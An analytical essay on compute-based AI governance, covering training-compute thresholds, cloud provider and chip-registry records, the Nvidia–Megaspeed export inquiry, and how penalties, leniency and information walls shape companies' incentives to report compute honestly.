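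If developers learn to do more with less compute, the threshold catches too few of the models that matter. The Reason Foundation says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that pace, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his order would take only about 2 × 10²⁵ in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), adds that this figure includes training after the main run, and a reply notes that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold. If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53, but several of its most capable models would not be frontier models under that law.

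Raising the EU's threshold would help with the first problem and make the second worse. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends updating thresholds and adding other measures alongside them, but the laws differ in how easily their thresholds can be updated. The 2023 order let the Commerce Secretary change the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year, and the legislature has to pass them.

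Another option is to drop compute as the trigger. *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that defines covered models by what they can do. This would catch a dangerous model that was trained with little compute. But a developer knows before training starts roughly how much compute it will use, whereas it discovers what the model can do only by testing it. A rule based on capability alone would therefore lose the advance warning that made the BIS proposal attractive. There is a good case for keeping a compute trigger for notice of planned training runs and using capability to decide which finished models need closer attention.

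### Energy reports as an indirect source

Large clusters draw so much power that energy records can help find them. Senator Warner's office (2026) has proposed that data centre operators disclose their energy and water needs to the states and towns where they build. A House bill, H.R. 9183, would go further by requiring operators of AI facilities above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impact every year to the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish the reports without confidential business information (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). Representative Don Beyer introduced the bill in June 2026, and it was still in committee in late November.

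The bill's purpose is environmental, but its threshold is close to the power draw of the cluster in the worked example. Sastry and colleagues' power estimate implies 1.25 kilowatts per H100, so the 37,000 chips would draw about 46 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment would probably push the site over the 50-megawatt threshold. An environmental report might therefore have revealed a data centre that its owner did not have to report under Executive Order 14110.

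Officials would learn from such a report that a large AI facility exists and roughly how big it is. They would still have to find out who was using it and which chips it contained, since newer chips do more calculation for the same power. The reports would also come only once a year, so a developer could start and finish a 90-day run between two of them.

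## Using the records of chipmakers and cloud providers

Energy reports can help officials find a large data centre, and companies already hold much of the information officials would want next. Chipmakers, server makers, data centre owners and cloud providers keep detailed records to fill orders, honour warranties and bill customers. A government could use these records to check developers' reports or to learn things that developers don't have to report.

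### What each company knows

No single company can follow a chip from the factory to a training run.

| Company | What its records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Serial numbers, sales and first buyers | Where a chip goes after the first buyer resells it |
| Foundry | How much silicon it made for each designer | Who buys the finished chips |
| Server maker | Which chips went into which server, and where it shipped the server | What happens after delivery |
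| Data centre owner | The site's location, power draw and equipment | What a tenant's machines are doing |
| Cloud provider | Customer identity, chip-hours and network traffic | The customer's code and data |

Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which resell them inside servers, sometimes through distributors. Nvidia may then have only a chip's serial number and the server maker's name, while the server maker has the buyer's name and a cloud company has the user's. An official tracing one chip has to combine records from three or four companies, often each in a different country, and can't follow the chip past a company that resold it without recording the serial number.

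None of these companies normally knows what a customer is computing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that cloud companies do not look at customers' code or data without permission, except to keep the service running or when the law compels them. Customers can also encrypt their data. A provider may therefore know that a customer ran 10,000 chips at full capacity for six weeks without knowing whether the result was a customer-service model or one that designs proteins. Its records also don't show how the model is used after the customer copies it to someone else's machines.

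### Four roles for a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers as go-betweens for regulators, similar to the role banks play when they look for money laundering.

A provider acts as a securer when it protects the models and data on its machines from theft. Large providers already guard their buildings and networks well enough to stop opportunistic thieves, but according to the paper, these measures are almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. As a record keeper, the provider records who used how much compute and discloses this only when the law requires it. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether their work matches what they have declared. As an enforcer, it limits or ends service to customers who break the rules.

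Most of this takes little new technology, because providers already collect the records and suspend accounts. They cannot yet block one particular model, because they would have to look inside the customer's workload to recognise it.

The harder problem is independence, because some providers, including Google, also develop frontier models. The paper's rules are meant to cover such companies, so that nobody can escape them by calling a training run "internal". That closes a loophole in the wording, but Google would still be checking itself. Providers make the best verifiers when they are separate businesses from the developers, and even then a provider may be reluctant to report a customer who spends billions with it.

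### What usage data reveals about a workload

A cloud provider can learn a lot about a workload without reading its contents. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes a method in which the provider first lists the few hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently, and excludes customers who have not rented one. It then confirms the remaining customers' identities and asks what they plan to run.

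It then compares the answer with measurements. According to the paper, large-scale training in 2024 kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips exchanged data with one another in regular patterns and communicated little with the outside internet. A service that answers users' questions should look different, because requests arrive from outside and rise and fall during the day. Six providers, large and small, told the researchers that they often already collect this kind of data to make their services run better.

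Experiments suggest that different kinds of workload leave distinctive patterns in these records. Researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, on records from more than 3,000 AI workloads at MIT, and it told ten types of model apart with 95% accuracy. Other classifiers, using only power draw, did about as well on scientific workloads. But the researchers in these experiments mostly ran the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so the data was tidier than a commercial cloud's would be.

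Even 95% accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large workloads in a year, of which 10 are training runs that the customer must report, and its classifier identifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It would find nine or ten of the reportable runs, but it would also flag about 50 of the other 990 workloads. About five out of six flagged workloads would therefore not need to be reported. A provider could reasonably use such a result to decide which customers to question, but it would be a poor basis for cutting off their service.

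Measuring the amount of compute is easier, because billing records give a ceiling. A customer who rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days has access to:

20,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 5.2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations

That customer could not have trained a model with much more than 10²⁶ operations on those chips. At a realistic 35% of peak speed, the total would be nearer 3.6 × 10²⁵, and the customer may have divided it among a dozen experiments. Counters inside the chips can narrow the estimate by recording how busy the chips were. Power readings also help, although power use does not rise in proportion to speed.

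A customer could stay under the reporting threshold by splitting a training run between providers, since each sees only its own share. By the arithmetic used earlier for reportable clusters, 37,000 H100s reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A developer could rent that many from one provider for 45 days, save the half-trained model, and finish at another. Each provider would count only about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total, since both providers would see a cluster fast enough to reach the threshold. Someone would still have to combine the two records. Customers could also disguise a training run by altering its traffic or power use, though Heim and colleagues expect that this would usually slow the work.

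Usage data cannot show which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a required safety test. A trusted execution environment might provide this evidence. It is a sealed area of a processor that can produce a signed statement about the code it ran without exposing the code. Nvidia's H100 and recent server processors from AMD and Intel have one. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated these methods for this purpose in commercial use.

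### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules that would have given cloud providers some of these duties. US providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its ultimate owner. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

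The proposal drew on two presidential orders, a January 2021 order on foreign hackers who rent American servers and Executive Order 14110. This mixed origin explains why it covered a foreigner renting one small server, who matters for hacking but hardly at all for frontier AI, and left out an American company renting 50,000 chips. The department could have ordered a provider to restrict an account, or all accounts from a country, but only over malicious cyber activity. As Heim and colleagues point out, it had no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later.

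The paper also reports criticism from a US advisory committee on telecommunications, which thought that identity checks on all foreign customers would do little against cyber threats while harming privacy and American competitiveness. Heim and colleagues prefer to check only customers, at home or abroad, who rent enough compute for frontier training. That is the better design for AI purposes because such customers are few, so a provider could investigate them as closely as banks investigate risky clients, including finding out who is behind a shell company. A provider with millions of accounts to check would probably just ask customers to upload a document, and a well-funded front company could pass that check.

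President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. This removed the basis for the reports on AI training but left the 2021 order in place, so the department could still finish the identity checks. It appears not to have done so. It has since pursued remote users through export rules instead, most recently in November 2026.

### Registering chips and checking where they are

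Customer checks begin once a chip is in a data centre. A chip registry, which Sastry and colleagues proposed as a shared ledger of transfers, would cover the journey there. It would work roughly as follows:

1. At manufacture, the designer gives each chip a serial number and a secret digital key, and enters the chip in the registry.
2. At each sale, the seller and the buyer both confirm the transfer. If only one does, the entry stays open and an official asks why.
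3. At installation, the owner records the address of the site.
4. From then on, the registry's staff check a sample of chips against their recorded addresses, by visiting or by signal.
5. When a chip fails, the owner records its disposal and gives proof. Without this step, "it broke" would explain any missing chip.

The check by signal relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Because the signal travelled there and back:

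greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 150 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The south coast of the Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

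In practice the bound is larger than the true distance, because signals in optical fibre move at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables take detours. If a chip is 300 kilometres from the server along 450 kilometres of cable, the round trip would take 4.5 milliseconds, and signing the reply might add one more. The server could conclude only that the chip was within 825 kilometres. Replies to several servers in different places narrow the area, because the chip must lie within range of all of them.

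An owner can make a nearby chip seem far away by delaying its reply, but cannot make a distant chip seem near. Routing the answer through a machine close to the server doesn't help, because the chip itself must sign each new number. A smuggler would have to extract the secret key and install it in a device near the server, so the method depends on how well the chip protects that key. Even if the key is perfectly protected, a chip without power cannot answer, so the registry cannot tell whether it is in a warehouse or in another country. Location checks also do not address developers who rent the chip remotely.

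Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. That version would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, and would have made exporters report chips that turned up in the wrong place. The bill appears not to have become law by the time Congress held hearings on chip smuggling in December 2026.

Nvidia has meanwhile deployed its own software, called Fleet Intelligence, to help detect and prevent smuggling, according to *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), the chief executive's written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025 as a service that customers could choose to install. Honest customers may well want it, because it also helps them track faults. Smugglers would decline it, so voluntary software mostly confirms the location of chips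 that were not a concern.

### Megaspeed and the seller's own checks

The Megaspeed inquiry has tested what a seller can establish about its customer. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, but it is unclear whether it would have done so without the request.

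*Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (Prokerala, 2026), a wire report, gives Huang's account from his Senate testimony of 3 December. Nvidia staff visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence for claims that chips had gone to China. Some of the equipment was still in boxes, and Nvidia's general counsel halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes.

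Nvidia's public statements went further than these visits could justify. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says Ties to Company in Spy Probe Were ‘Normal’* (2026) reported that, at the end of October 2026, Huang said the company had checked to make sure Megaspeed did not illegally send its processors to China. But Nvidia's staff could not open every box, so they could say only that they had found nothing in what they saw.

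Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement, reproduced in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had "confirmed" there was no evidence of violations. The US government has not endorsed that claim. The joint statement gives no result for BIS's June 2025 visit and says the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation of the company.

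According to Prokerala, Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed to reports that placed some of Megaspeed's chips in Shanghai, and accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of misleading the public about the danger. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asking whether companies can be trusted with such technology without permanent oversight. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

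In his written statement, Huang says he did not think Megaspeed was diverting chips. He adds that, as far as he is aware, Nvidia has made no sales of restricted chips to buyers that it believed were involved in diversion or would be. He also told senators that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

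Public evidence does not yet show whether Megaspeed sent chips to China or, if it did, whether anyone at Nvidia knew. The joint statement mentions 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, but it announces no charges against Megaspeed and makes no accusation against Nvidia. A Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia. According to Gioino (2026) in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, they would show what the company had been told.

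Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Bloomberg traced imports of that value to the period after Nvidia said it had cut Megaspeed off. Server makers and distributors also hold Nvidia hardware, so the figure does not show that Nvidia sold those chips, nor does it show that any of them reached China. It does suggest that a customer on a designer's "no sell" list can still have other ways to buy.

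### Testing a company's records

Even by Nvidia's own account, its staff reached a point where they could refuse to ship more chips but could not find out about those already delivered. It is also unclear how quickly the government heard. When Senator Mike Rounds asked when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department of its decision, Huang said he did not know the details.

Companies accept audits more readily than other remedies. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors and verify its export compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). However, the firm is working for the company it is examining. A census also counts only the chips present now, so it will reveal missing ones only if the auditors have a full list of past deliveries from someone other than Megaspeed. An audit is more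 useful when a regulator chooses the auditor and sees the full results.

That list of deliveries is an example of a duplicate record, meaning two parties' separate accounts of one event. A false account goes undetected only if both parties give it, and a seller who wants to be paid has little reason to leave a delivery off its books. This improvement would probably cost the least, because the server maker, the buyer and the customs office already keep such records, and Bloomberg's import figure shows how much an outside source can add. Duplicate records are less conclusive about how companies use their compute. If a developer declares a training run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations and its cloud provider's records allow for 2 × 10²⁶, the developer may have hidden a reportable run or may have used the difference for experiments. The gap gives an official reason to ask but does not show which happened.

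Liability for false statements discourages lying but does less to prevent ignorance. A seller who never looks inside the boxes can truthfully say that it knows of no diversion. US export law counts deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but a prosecutor still has to prove that the avoidance was deliberate. A duty to make specified checks, and to report at once when a customer obstructs them, would be easier to enforce. Under such a duty, Nvidia would have had to report the unopened boxes in 2025, whatever its staff believed.

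Government inspectors can check more thoroughly than a supplier's staff, especially if they choose which machines to examine. Suppose a buyer's records list 10,000 chips and 5% are missing. If an inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see each chip, the chance that all 60 are present is 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5%. To detect a 1% loss with the same confidence, the inspector would need to check about 300. A modest team could do that at most sites, but the calculation assumes that the inspector can see every chip selected. If the owner keeps some boxes shut, the missing chips may all be ones recorded as being in those boxes.

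American inspectors also have limited authority abroad. BIS carried out its 2025 check on Megaspeed with Singaporean officers, and it would need similar cooperation in each country where US chips end up. Sellers could make inspections easier by writing inspection rights into their contracts, including the right to open any box, so that a buyer who refused would be in breach.

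## Getting truthful reports when a report can lead to restriction

Inspectors can check only a sample of chips and sites, so most of what officials know about compute will still come from companies. A company that expects a report to bring delay or refusal has a reason to hold it back. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal AI testing body, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough compute. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the Trump administration then asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The request may have been justified, since intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results.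 But the next company to make such a discovery will know that reporting it may lead to a request to pause.

### The condition for honest reporting

A company that cares only about money will report truthfully when

p × C + a < d × F

where

- p is the probability that the report leads to a restriction, such as a delayed training run;
- C is what the restriction would cost the company;
- a is the cost of the paperwork;
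- d is the probability that officials catch a company that hides its compute;
- F is the penalty it then pays.

Suppose a report carries a 10% chance of a restriction that would cost a company $500 million, and the paperwork costs $1 million. Reporting then costs the company an average of 0.10 × $500 million + $1 million = $51 million. If officials would catch 30% of the companies that hide compute, the penalty must exceed $51 million ÷ 0.30 = $170 million for hiding to cost more than reporting on average.

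New York's RAISE Act falls far short of that. *Section 1427. Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At a 30% chance of detection, the maximum first fine has an expected cost of $300,000, which is less than the cost of the paperwork. On money alone, the company would stay silent even if its report could never lead to a restriction. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators had originally set the maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million. Even a $10 million fine would outweigh only a 0.4% chance of losing $500 million.

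The comparison is a little unfair to New York, because its law mainly requires safety frameworks and incident reports and does not require permission to train a model. The same fines would matter much more in a law under which a report could stop a training run.

Much of what the formula omits favours honesty. An executive who knowingly lies to a federal agency can go to prison, so the penalty doesn't fall only on the company. Customers and investors may leave a company that officials have caught lying. A company that files every quarter also has to keep its false reports consistent with each other, and officials who catch one will check later reports more closely. But a start-up close to bankruptcy may not worry about a fine it could never pay. Managers also act on their own estimate of p, which one well-publicised pause could raise sharply.

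The formula also assumes that a company caught hiding compute pays the fine and escapes the restriction. If officials would impose the same restriction, with the same probability, on a company they catch, the condition becomes

F > (p × C × (1 − d) + a) ÷ d

With the same figures, the penalty must exceed $120 million. If officials would catch 90% of hidden compute, it need only exceed about $6.7 million, because the company would probably face the restriction whether it reported or not. Good outside records, such as those of cloud providers, can therefore do more to encourage honest reporting than very large fines. This works only if officials find the hidden compute before the training run ends, because a company loses much less from a restriction on a finished run.

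### Ways to avoid a report

A developer can use several cloud providers at once instead of switching between them halfway through a training run. Each provider's chips train a copy of the model on different data, and the copies periodically combine what they have learned. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls splitting a run this way to escape oversight "compute structuring". Providers that pooled their records might notice the traffic between the copies, but it can be infrequent. The copies of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to avoid detection could wait longer.

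*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites start-ups that have trained models across continents, though only up to 10 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. If training across continents scales up, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitor smaller clusters, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, as *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests. These measures would all intrude on more people, and a competent adversary might still disguise the traffic.

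A developer can also split a run among subsidiaries so that no single company passes the threshold. Legislators can prevent this by adding up the compute of all companies under common control.

A developer can log training as customer service or safety work without changing the computation. Larsen and Dean expect "significant adversarial pressure" of this kind if governments use compute disclosures to verify a slowdown. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a legal way to avoid restriction, in which a company trains a large model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to teach a smaller model that stays below the threshold and goes on sale. New York's definition of a frontier developer would cover this company because it includes anyone who has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.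 Officials would still have to find out that the unreleased model existed.

Moving abroad to avoid regulation works best for a company that does not need customers at home. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so it covers a company that trains abroad and sells to New Yorkers, but not one that trains abroad and keeps the model for its own research.

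The simplest way to avoid a reporting requirement is to keep training compute below the threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a developer that had planned a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ can stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵, giving up a tenth of the compute and probably little of the capability. This breaks no rule, and if compute were a reliable measure of danger, the model would also be slightly safer. Officials could look for an unusual number of models just under the threshold, but there are too few frontier developers for such a cluster to be strong evidence.

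Models also fall below the threshold for other reasons. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits many recent gains in capability to better algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and since June the company has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently. A company trying to hide under the threshold would be unlikely to ask the government to lower it.

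### Lessons from banks, pilots and exporters

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and customers used to avoid the report by making several smaller deposits. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split deposits for that purpose, even if the money was honestly earned. Sastry and colleagues cite a tax rule for other businesses, which must report cash above $10,000 that they receive in "two or more related transactions".

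Like the US rules on reporting cash deposits, a compute law could add related jobs together and forbid anyone to split a run to avoid a report. It should require proof that the developer meant to avoid a report, since a developer may use two providers only because neither has enough chips. US tax authorities ran into this problem when they seized money from small-business owners who had regularly deposited just under $10,000 of lawful income. They largely gave up such seizures in 2014 after public complaints.

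Aviation is the best-known case of separating the agency that collects reports from the one that punishes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, started a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to their regulator, so NASA took over the collection in 1976. NASA has no power over pilots, and it removes names before it shares what it learns. The FAA agrees not to use the reports for enforcement, except for accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for most unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. NASA has since received well over a million reports.

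The aviation scheme would not transfer easily to compute. Removing names protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed its proposed thresholds, so an anonymous report of a 10²⁶-operation training run would narrow the source to a few companies. The waiver also covers only honest mistakes, whereas a company that hides a cluster does so deliberately.

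The model suits incident reports and miscounted operations better. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), written before legislators amended the act, found no apparent safe harbour for good-faith early reports that a developer later corrected. If a developer could revise its estimate within 30 days without penalty, it would have less reason to delay reporting until it was certain of the figures.

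Export enforcement is the closest comparison, because the offenders are companies and much of the evidence is in their own files. BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) set the base penalty for an ordinary violation at no more than half the value of the transaction if the exporter disclosed it, and no more than the full value if it did not. If only those caps mattered, an exporter with a $100 million violation would be choosing between a certain $50 million penalty and a chance of a $100 million one, so it would disclose only if it thought officials were more likely than not to find out. Under the same rule, BIS counts a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation against the company, which strengthens the incentive to disclose. BIS also removed an old cap of $125,000 on penalties for disclosed violations, because it thought such small penalties deterred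 nobody. The change strengthened deterrence but could also make disclosure much more expensive.

In practice, outcomes have usually been milder than the caps allow. According to a note by the law firm Troutman, BIS has stressed that nearly all past disclosures ended in a warning letter or no action. JD Supra's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations* reports that BIS received 80% more disclosures of serious violations in the 2023 fiscal year than in 2022. Leniency may explain part of the rise, but the United States also tightened controls on Russia and on chips in 2022, so exporters probably had more violations to disclose.

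Recent cases have weakened the promise of leniency for companies that disclose violations. Exyte, a German company, disclosed that a Chinese subsidiary had helped supply goods worth $2.8 million to a blacklisted chipmaker, and BIS fined it $1.5 million. Integra Technologies paid $3.3 million over $6.67 million of goods that went to Russian users, while GlobalFoundries paid only $500,000 over shipments worth $17.1 million. Troutman warns that if BIS punishes disclosure more aggressively, companies may prefer to deal with violations internally.

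Agencies may also respond differently to the same disclosure. In *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*, Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026) describe a foreign company that disclosed its violations and avoided prosecution but still had to pay BIS $36 million. A compute regulator that promises leniency would need every other agency with power over the company to honour the promise.

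BIS has also made disclosure easier by letting exporters bundle minor violations into a short quarterly report, and it generally settles these within 60 days. This is sensible, but it would do little to persuade a company facing a serious restriction to report truthfully. In the worked example, removing all the paperwork would lower the necessary penalty only from $170 million to about $167 million.

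A reward for honest reporting could lower the penalty needed to deter false reports. If an honest company got its export licences three months sooner, and that was worth $20 million to it, the necessary penalty would fall to about $103 million. Officials should give the reward only after checking the reports, or companies will earn it for well-presented reports that may be false. BIS also gives exporters credit for earlier tips about other companies, and a similar credit for cloud providers and chip sellers would raise the chance of catching a developer that hides compute.

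### Should reports ever reach the agency that restricts?

Barring all information sharing between the two agencies would bring p close to zero. The company would then have only the $1 million paperwork cost to avoid, so a penalty above $3.3 million would be enough to deter misreporting at a 30% chance of detection.

The objection is that there may be little point in collecting data that can never trigger action. Sastry and colleagues observe that the legal system can penalise only violations that have been detected, and they list identifying where enforcement may be needed as one use of visibility. If a company reports that it will start training next week without a required safety test, it would be absurd for the agency to file the report away without acting.

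Defenders of a wall can reply that it only needs to stop officials from using a company's own report as evidence against that company. The collecting agency could still publish totals and advise on where to set thresholds, and the regulator could still act on anything it learned from cloud providers or inspectors. Without the wall, the company might file a false report, which would give the regulator nothing to act on anyway.

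The reply is persuasive for routine reports but weak in an emergency, when the information matters most. Legislators would probably add an exception for imminent danger, and companies would try to guess how often officials would use it. If they expected one report in fifty to fall under the exception and lead to a restriction, reporting would cost an average of $11 million and the necessary penalty would rise to about $37 million. The law should therefore define the exception narrowly and name the official who decides. It seems reasonable to protect a company from punishment for what it admits, but not from a safety rule that would have applied to its training run anyway.

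### Leaks and espionage

A company that doesn't fear the regulator may still worry about who else will read its report. Sastry and colleagues warn that an agency holding compute reports from every leading developer would be a "uniquely attractive target" for commercial and foreign spies. Staff who left the agency for a competitor would also take knowledge with them. Rivals who learn how much compute went into a model can work out how much they would have to spend to match it, and some of the details that regulators want may be secret even from most of the developer's own employees. A wall between agencies does not reduce the risk of these leaks. A 2% chance of a leak that would cost $300 million adds $6 million to the cost of reporting, and $20 million to the necessary penalty in the simple formula.

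One answer is for the government to hold less information. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined confidential evidence about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which findings depended on the missing material. A compute inspector could likewise examine exact figures on a company's premises and take away only a finding that the company was above or below the threshold, though outsiders would then have to trust the inspector.

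Governments also have to choose what information to share with one another. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal for government AI safety institutes, recommends asking whether a leak would expose proprietary information, advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. Low-risk information would go to all partners by default, and sensitive information only to trusted allies. By that test, a government could share the fact that a company had passed 10²⁶ operations more freely than details of the company's training methods.

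It is harder to say whether a leak would make AI development more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each has a level of capability and decides how much performance to give up for safety. The winner uses the technology, and a disaster that harms both states is more likely the less the winner invested in safety. In the model, states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but sacrifice safety to win when they learn that they are close.

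Whether open information is safer than secrecy depends on "decisiveness", meaning how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. In the main example, open information is safer below a decisiveness of 6 and more dangerous above it. In the extreme case, where any lead guarantees a win, the leader's level of safety equals its lead in capability divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how much a state minds losing, on a scale from 0 to 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.09 gives a safety level of only 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster when the leader uses the technology, while a lead of 0.9 removes the risk.

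Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States sped up its own satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. In the missile race, secrecy led American planners to overestimate the Soviet arsenal and build quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

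The model concerns states in a single race, whereas a regulator can punish companies that cut corners. The same effects could still occur among AI developers. If leaked compute reports showed one company far ahead, its rivals might stop trying to catch up, but if they showed several companies level, each might shorten its safety testing. Nobody has a good estimate of how decisive a small lead in AI would be, so a regulator should not assume that publishing exact figures would reduce racing.

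## What compute data can tell a government about AI

Even if every company reported its compute honestly, the reports would be only indirect evidence of who can build dangerous models now and who will be able to next year. From a company's chips, officials would have to infer the largest training run it could carry out, then how capable the resulting model would be, and then which other companies would soon catch up. Each inference adds an error, and the later errors are much larger than any mistake in counting chips.

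### From chips to capability

Suppose a company appears to have bought 100,000 H100-equivalents. Some of them may still be in boxes or waiting for power. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025 but that only about 16 million were running, assuming a delay of about three months between sale and use. At the same ratio, the company would have 80,000 chips at work. Over 90 days at 35% of peak speed, its largest possible training run would be:

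80,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That figure is an upper limit, because the company would have to stop serving customers and running experiments to reach it. If it could spare only a fifth of its chips, the run would come to about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and officials who had treated the limit as an estimate would be too high by a factor of five. A longer run would raise the total, but officials can't tell from a chip count how long a company plans to train.

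Companies also get very different amounts of capability from their compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was larger than the models before it, but it scored 137 on an index that combines many capability tests, while o3 scored 149, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. An official who ranked the two models by size would therefore have misjudged which was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of o3's gain over the earlier GPT-4o.

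To predict which companies will matter next year, a government needs to project both their chips and their methods. Suppose a company's computing power grows 2.5 times in a year, in line with recent chip sales, and better methods let it do the same work with a sixth of the operations. Its effective compute then grows 15-fold, so a company with a fifteenth of the compute behind today's best model could match that model within a year, though the leaders would probably have better models by then. If methods become only 1.7 times as efficient in a year, a company would need to start with about a quarter of that compute. Officials would therefore have many more companies to watch at the faster rate, even if their chip counts were accurate.

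### What outsiders can count

Analysts can count chips fairly well without any legal powers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, drawn from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* explains that the records begin in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others. The missing earlier years matter little because the stock has grown so fast that the last two years' shipments make up most of it.

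According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Counting units instead of computing power can understate growth. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

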